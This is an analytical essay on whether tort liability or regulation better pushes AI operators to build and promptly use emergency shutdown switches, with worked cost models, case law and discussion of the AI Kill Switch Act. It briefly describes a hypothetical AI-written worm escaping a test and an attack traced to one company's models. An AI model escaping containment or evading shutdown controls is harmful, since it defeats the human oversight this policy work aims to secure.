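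When an AI system may need an emergency shutdown at night, the engineer on duty has the logs and the regulator doesn't. To decide on shutdowns itself rather than leave them to the operator, a regulator would need constant access to every developer's monitors and its own staff to watch them overnight. Courts avoid that expense because they examine an operator's conduct only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, considers this saving a basic advantage of negligence liability.

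A regulator can partly make up for its lack of information by setting a deadline that runs from the operator's own alert, much as the deadline in the federal pipeline rule runs from when a company identifies a rupture. But an operator could then avoid deadlines by classifying fewer alerts as severe.

When the government orders a shutdown, it knows who received the order and can check whether the system is still running. It doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Because the operator may know that the alarm is false, orders should be reviewed quickly, but operators should still have to obey them. Limited assets weaken fines as much as they weaken damages, since a company with $10 million can't pay a penalty of $20 million a day. Against such a company, officials need criminal penalties or the power to switch off the machines themselves.

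| Test | Building a working switch | Using it without an order | Obeying an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The operator knows the design, but a regulator can test the result | The operator, by far | The regulator can check whether the operator obeyed |
| Can the operator pay? | Small operators often can't | Small operators often can't | A poor operator can't pay fines either |
| Would anyone sue? | Only after harm, and only if victims can trace it | Only after harm, though logs can prove the delay | The government can act without a victim |
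| What does it cost to run? | Little, for a few developers | Constant supervision would be expensive | One check for each order |
| Better lever | Regulation for the minimum, liability for anything beyond it | Liability, with a clear deadline and good-faith protection | Regulation |

Liability is better suited than regulation to influencing the decision to use the shutdown switch, but it may still be too weak. In the base example, the operator faces liability and still stops 4.3 hours late.

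### Weil's dispute with van der Merwe and colleagues

In May 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagined in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could well be liable under existing law, but they would still choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They want tort law mainly to fill the gaps until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards.

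That August, Weil replied that liability should lead, because the main problem is that AI developers don't bear the risks they create. A government can tax carbon dioxide because each ton does roughly the same harm. Nobody can set a similar tax on a decision to train a model, because the danger is too unclear beforehand. But victims can often trace the harm to a particular system later, and damages can then serve the same purpose as a tax. The July attack supports this argument in that the harm came from one company's models. It also weakens the argument, since Hugging Face learned whose models they were only because OpenAI happened to find its credentials.

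Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms when they consider it enormous, and that no company can pay more than it owns. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address this. But a rule requiring a working shutdown switch applies whatever the size of the possible disaster, even if no near miss comes first.

Courts are also slow. A tort case can take years, and most end in a settlement, as *Garcia* did, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Weil agrees, and wants legislators to write strict liability and punitive damages into statute, because companies respond to what they expect to pay, even before any court has made an award. But existing tort law has the great advantage of already applying to AI, and Weil's version would have to wait for legislators just as regulation does. (State legislatures could act without Congress.)

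Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about overconfident developers. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the prize's value, and the developer most willing to risk liability may likewise be the one that most underestimates the danger. The same mistake delays a shutdown. In the base example, an operator that always puts the chance of a real emergency at half its true value stops an hour later, just as it would if its share of the harm were halved. Weil proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer can refuse to cover a release, but it may not learn of an overnight alert in time to influence the shutdown.

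Weil's best argument is that regulators understand the newest models less well than the developers do, so they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. A liable company would follow most of the clearly worthwhile rules anyway. Strict liability also rewards a company for inventing a precaution that no regulator has thought of, while negligence mostly enforces precautions that already exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators can fall behind and that the industry may gain too much influence over them. They reply that judges and juries also lack expertise, and that many of the experts who could help have close ties to the companies.

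A regulator needs to know much less to measure how fast an off-switch works than to decide whether a model is safe, so Weil's objection is fairly weak against switch requirements. It is much stronger against a regulator that tries to specify the switch's design. For example, a rule written in 2025 might have required a single button that shuts down the whole cluster. OpenAI's Control Room, which can stop a single job in 35 seconds, is far more useful because its false alarms do little harm.

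Both sides also claim to be better for innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage AI work whose benefits go mostly to other people. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly, and considers letting developers take risks without liability a badly aimed subsidy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) notes that many successful technologies had limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rockets and social media. But the vaccines and rockets were also heavily regulated. The US government licenses commercial rocket launches, requires insurance, and often requires a way to destroy a rocket that goes off course. Social media had little such regulation. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) call its legal immunity a mistake that Congress shouldn't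 repeat for AI.

A rule that made operators liable only for harm that occurs after a credible alert would discourage very little innovation, because a company could avoid most of the cost by responding to alerts. On shutdowns, van der Merwe and colleagues therefore make the stronger case for requiring a shutdown switch, while Weil is more convincing on making companies pay when they don't use it.

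### Whether companies stop at the minimum

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, criticised the AI Kill Switch Act days after its introduction. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he said it could create "a sort of false baseline of safety," with companies only meeting the government's requirements instead of competing to be safer. The worry is reasonable because the bill sets no time limit for the switch it requires. A switch that takes an hour might satisfy the law as well as one that takes 35 seconds.

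*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains when companies would do more than a regulator requires. In the model, the regulator can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones, so it sets one standard for all of them. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but has too little incentive to prevent it because it might not be sued or might be unable to pay.

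Suppose two operators each spend money every year on switches, monitors and night staff. An operator that spends $x million a year causes $H/x million of harm a year on average, where H is 4 for the safer operator and 100 for the more dangerous one. The sum of spending and harm is lowest when x = √H, which is $2 million for the safer operator and $10 million for the other. An operator that expects to pay only a share q of the harm spends $√(qH) million. If a regulator has to set one spending standard for both operators and there is no liability, their combined spending and harm is lowest at a standard of $7.2 million each. The table shows the yearly total of spending and harm for both operators.

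| Share of harm operators expect to pay (q) | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both together | Best minimum when used together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $56.3 million | $28.8 million | $28.8 million | $7.2 million |
| 36% | $27.2 million | $28.8 million | $26.7 million | $2 million |
| 64% | $24.6 million | $28.8 million | $24.5 million | $2 million |
| 100% | $24 million | $28.8 million | $24 million | None needed |

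When q is 36%, the dangerous operator spends $6 million, three times the minimum, because it fears lawsuits. When q is 5%, both operators spend exactly $7.2 million, and liability adds nothing to their spending. Thierer's prediction therefore comes true when liability is weak, as it probably is for many AI operators today. But abolishing the minimum would then nearly double the total cost, so raising q is a better remedy.

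Competition also hasn't been a reliable substitute. OpenAI could have competed on safety in July 2026, but it left its cybersecurity tests unmonitored. Customers can't easily reward careful internal testing that they never see.

Thierer also fears that officials would misuse a power to shut down information systems, and according to Reason, Congress abandoned an "internet kill switch" proposal in 2010 partly because of that concern. The concern supports strict limits on shutdown orders, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring a switch that the company itself controls.

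### When a minimum makes negligence work better

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued for using both liability and regulation, even for companies that can pay damages and will certainly be sued. In their model, a company doesn't know how much care a court will require. Taking more care reduces both the harm and the chance that the court finds the company careless. The company takes too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, because a little more care barely changes that chance, and slightly too much, to be safe, when the standard is almost certain.

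A regulatory minimum helps in the first situation and makes the second worse. Kolstad and colleagues recommend combining liability and regulation when the standard is very uncertain, when companies expect courts to be lenient, or when further precautions are expensive. Otherwise, they recommend using only one. No court has yet decided how long an AI operator may investigate before stopping an agent, so the standard for shutdowns is very uncertain.

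A regulatory minimum can matter even to a company that already meets it. Suppose a cloud provider is deciding how to cover the night. It thinks there is a 50% chance a court would accept having nobody on duty, a 25% chance the court would require an engineer on call, and a 25% chance it would require one at a desk. If the court finds the provider careless, the provider pays for all the harm.

| Night cover | Yearly cost | Average yearly harm | Provider's expected cost with no rule | Expected cost if the law requires an engineer on call |
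|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $10 million | $5 million | Not allowed |
| Engineer on call | $1 million | $6 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Engineer at a desk | $3 million | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |

With no rule, the provider keeps an engineer on call. If the law requires an on-call engineer, no court will accept less, so the provider sees a 50% chance that a court would demand an engineer at a desk. It then pays for an engineer at a desk, which is also the best choice for society, although the law doesn't require it. Kolstad and colleagues would therefore set the minimum below the ideal level of care when liability is also in force. A minimum at the ideal level would usually push companies past it.

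The result depends on how the provider interprets the rule. If it concludes that courts will now accept an engineer on call as sufficient, its expected cost falls to $1 million and it has no reason to do more. This is Thierer's false baseline. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a regulatory minimum rules out lower standards without making higher ones less likely. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that their proof needs another mild assumption.

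Money can't fully compensate victims for death or serious injury, which is a further reason to use both liability and regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone can work badly in such cases if potential victims can also change how much risk they face, and that adding safety rules may help.

### Breaking the rules and complying with them

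A victim may find it much easier to prove negligence if the company broke a safety statute. US courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness if legislators meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If a statute required developers to stop an agent within 30 minutes of a severe alert, the patient in the hospital example could point to the missed deadline instead of arguing about what a reasonable engineer would have done. She would still have to prove that the delay caused her injury.

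The AI Kill Switch Act would help her less. A developer with no working switch would clearly violate it, but one that was slow to use its switch before any order arrived would not. A late incident report would also violate it, although a judge might say the reporting duty exists to inform the government, not to protect patients.

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that complying with the rules is normally evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the company should have done more. They warn that if legislators made compliance a complete defence, this would discourage companies from doing more than the rules require and could freeze safety practices while people still know little about AI safety.

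In the base example, a compliance defence that halved the operator's share of the harm to 2.5% would delay its shutdown by an hour. A complete defence would leave reputation as the operator's only financial reason to stop before an order arrived. Good-faith protection has the opposite effect because it shields the operator from liability for stopping. Legislators could sensibly offer full protection for a reasonable shutdown but only partial credit for following the rules while the harm continued.

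Schwartzstein and Shleifer take a middle position, on the premise that innovation can benefit society more than it benefits the innovator. They find that complying with regulation should block tort claims entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others. A complete defence makes most sense when the regulator can define safe conduct precisely. A regulator could define how fast a shutdown switch must work, but could hardly do the same for every decision about when to use it.

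### Federal law and state lawsuits

Federal law can also override, or "pre-empt", claims under state law. The AI Kill Switch Act has no pre-emption clause, so courts would have to decide whether a particular lawsuit conflicted with it.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest how courts might decide whether federal regulation blocks a liability suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver couldn't sue over a car without an airbag, because the federal safety standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection could sue over the drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved it, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission.

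An operator that can stop its own system at any time looks more like the drug manufacturer. Holding it liable for delay wouldn't conflict with a federal duty to have a shutdown switch, since the operator could easily have met that duty and stopped the system sooner. *Geier* would matter more if federal rules deliberately let companies choose between slowing a model down and stopping it. A company that chose to slow its model down could then argue that no jury may hold it liable for that choice.

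Congress could settle the matter expressly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But it would preserve laws that apply to everyone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An ordinary negligence claim over a late shutdown would therefore probably survive. A state law of the kind Ramakrishnan suggests, which would charge developers extra damages for failing to disclose an incident, would be more likely to be blocked.

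Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the federal one should stand. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This could strengthen liability if victims could sue for a breach of the federal duty, since one clear standard would apply across the country. But if only officials could enforce the duty, victims might lose state claims without gaining a federal one.

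Congress could set one national shutdown deadline without abolishing the lawsuits that encourage companies to meet it. Supporters of a single national law have a fair point about cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is expensive, confusing and self-defeating. An engineer can't follow 50 different shutdown deadlines in an emergency. But a fixed national rule could also go out of date quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

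### Waiting for an order

Giving a regulator the power to order shutdowns can make operators slower to act on their own, because an order, unlike a voluntary shutdown, gives them a defence against customers' claims.

Suppose the operator in the base example would owe customers $10 million for a false alarm, and the chance that the emergency is real has reached 50%. If it expected no order, the operator would stop, since its threshold is 43%. Now suppose it expects an order in six hours whether or not the alarm is real. If the emergency is real, waiting adds $500,000 an hour to what the operator expects to pay victims, or $3 million over the six hours. Since the chance of a real emergency is 50%, the expected addition is $1.5 million. Waiting also spares the operator a 50% chance of owing customers $10 million, an expected saving of $5 million. The operator therefore waits, and if the emergency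 is real, the victims lose another $60 million.

Good-faith protection would remove the $5 million saving, so the operator would stop at once. Greater liability to victims would have the same effect. If the operator expected to pay for half the harm instead of 5%, six hours of waiting would cost it $15 million on average.

An operator that delays a shutdown can't count on the lack of an order as an excuse. A jury is unlikely to sympathize with an operator that decided to shut down its system but then waited in order to protect itself legally. But liability affects the operator's decision only if it expects such a lawsuit, and victims may never learn about the internal discussion.

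Even a real order may not fully protect an operator from liability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models down for everyone. An American customer could argue that the order didn't prohibit serving Americans, and Anthropic could reply that it had no other practical way to comply. An order would avoid this dispute if it named the systems to stop and expressly protected whatever the operator had to do to comply.

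### Operators in other countries

Thierer objects that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. This limit on jurisdiction applies to lawsuits as well as shutdown orders. A victim in Ohio may win damages against a foreign operator but be unable to collect them if the operator keeps its money at home and the courts there won't enforce the judgment. A foreign company worth $50 billion with only $10 million in the United States may therefore respond to liability like a company worth $10 million. In the base example, an operator with less than $100 million to lose never stops.

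Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but he doubts it is practical. He also notes that liability and most regulation become weaker if governments take over AI development.

Liability and regulation both still reach foreign companies that want something from the country where the harm occurs. A government could require any developer selling AI services there to hold local insurance and keep someone on call who can carry out a shutdown order. That would cover the foreign companies with the most customers, but not a laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

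An agent controlled from another country may also use machines in its victim's country. If it attacks an Ohio hospital through a server rented in Virginia, the cloud provider that owns the server can suspend the account, and American courts and officials both have authority over that provider. If all the machines are abroad and nobody there will act, the hospital can only disconnect its own computers.
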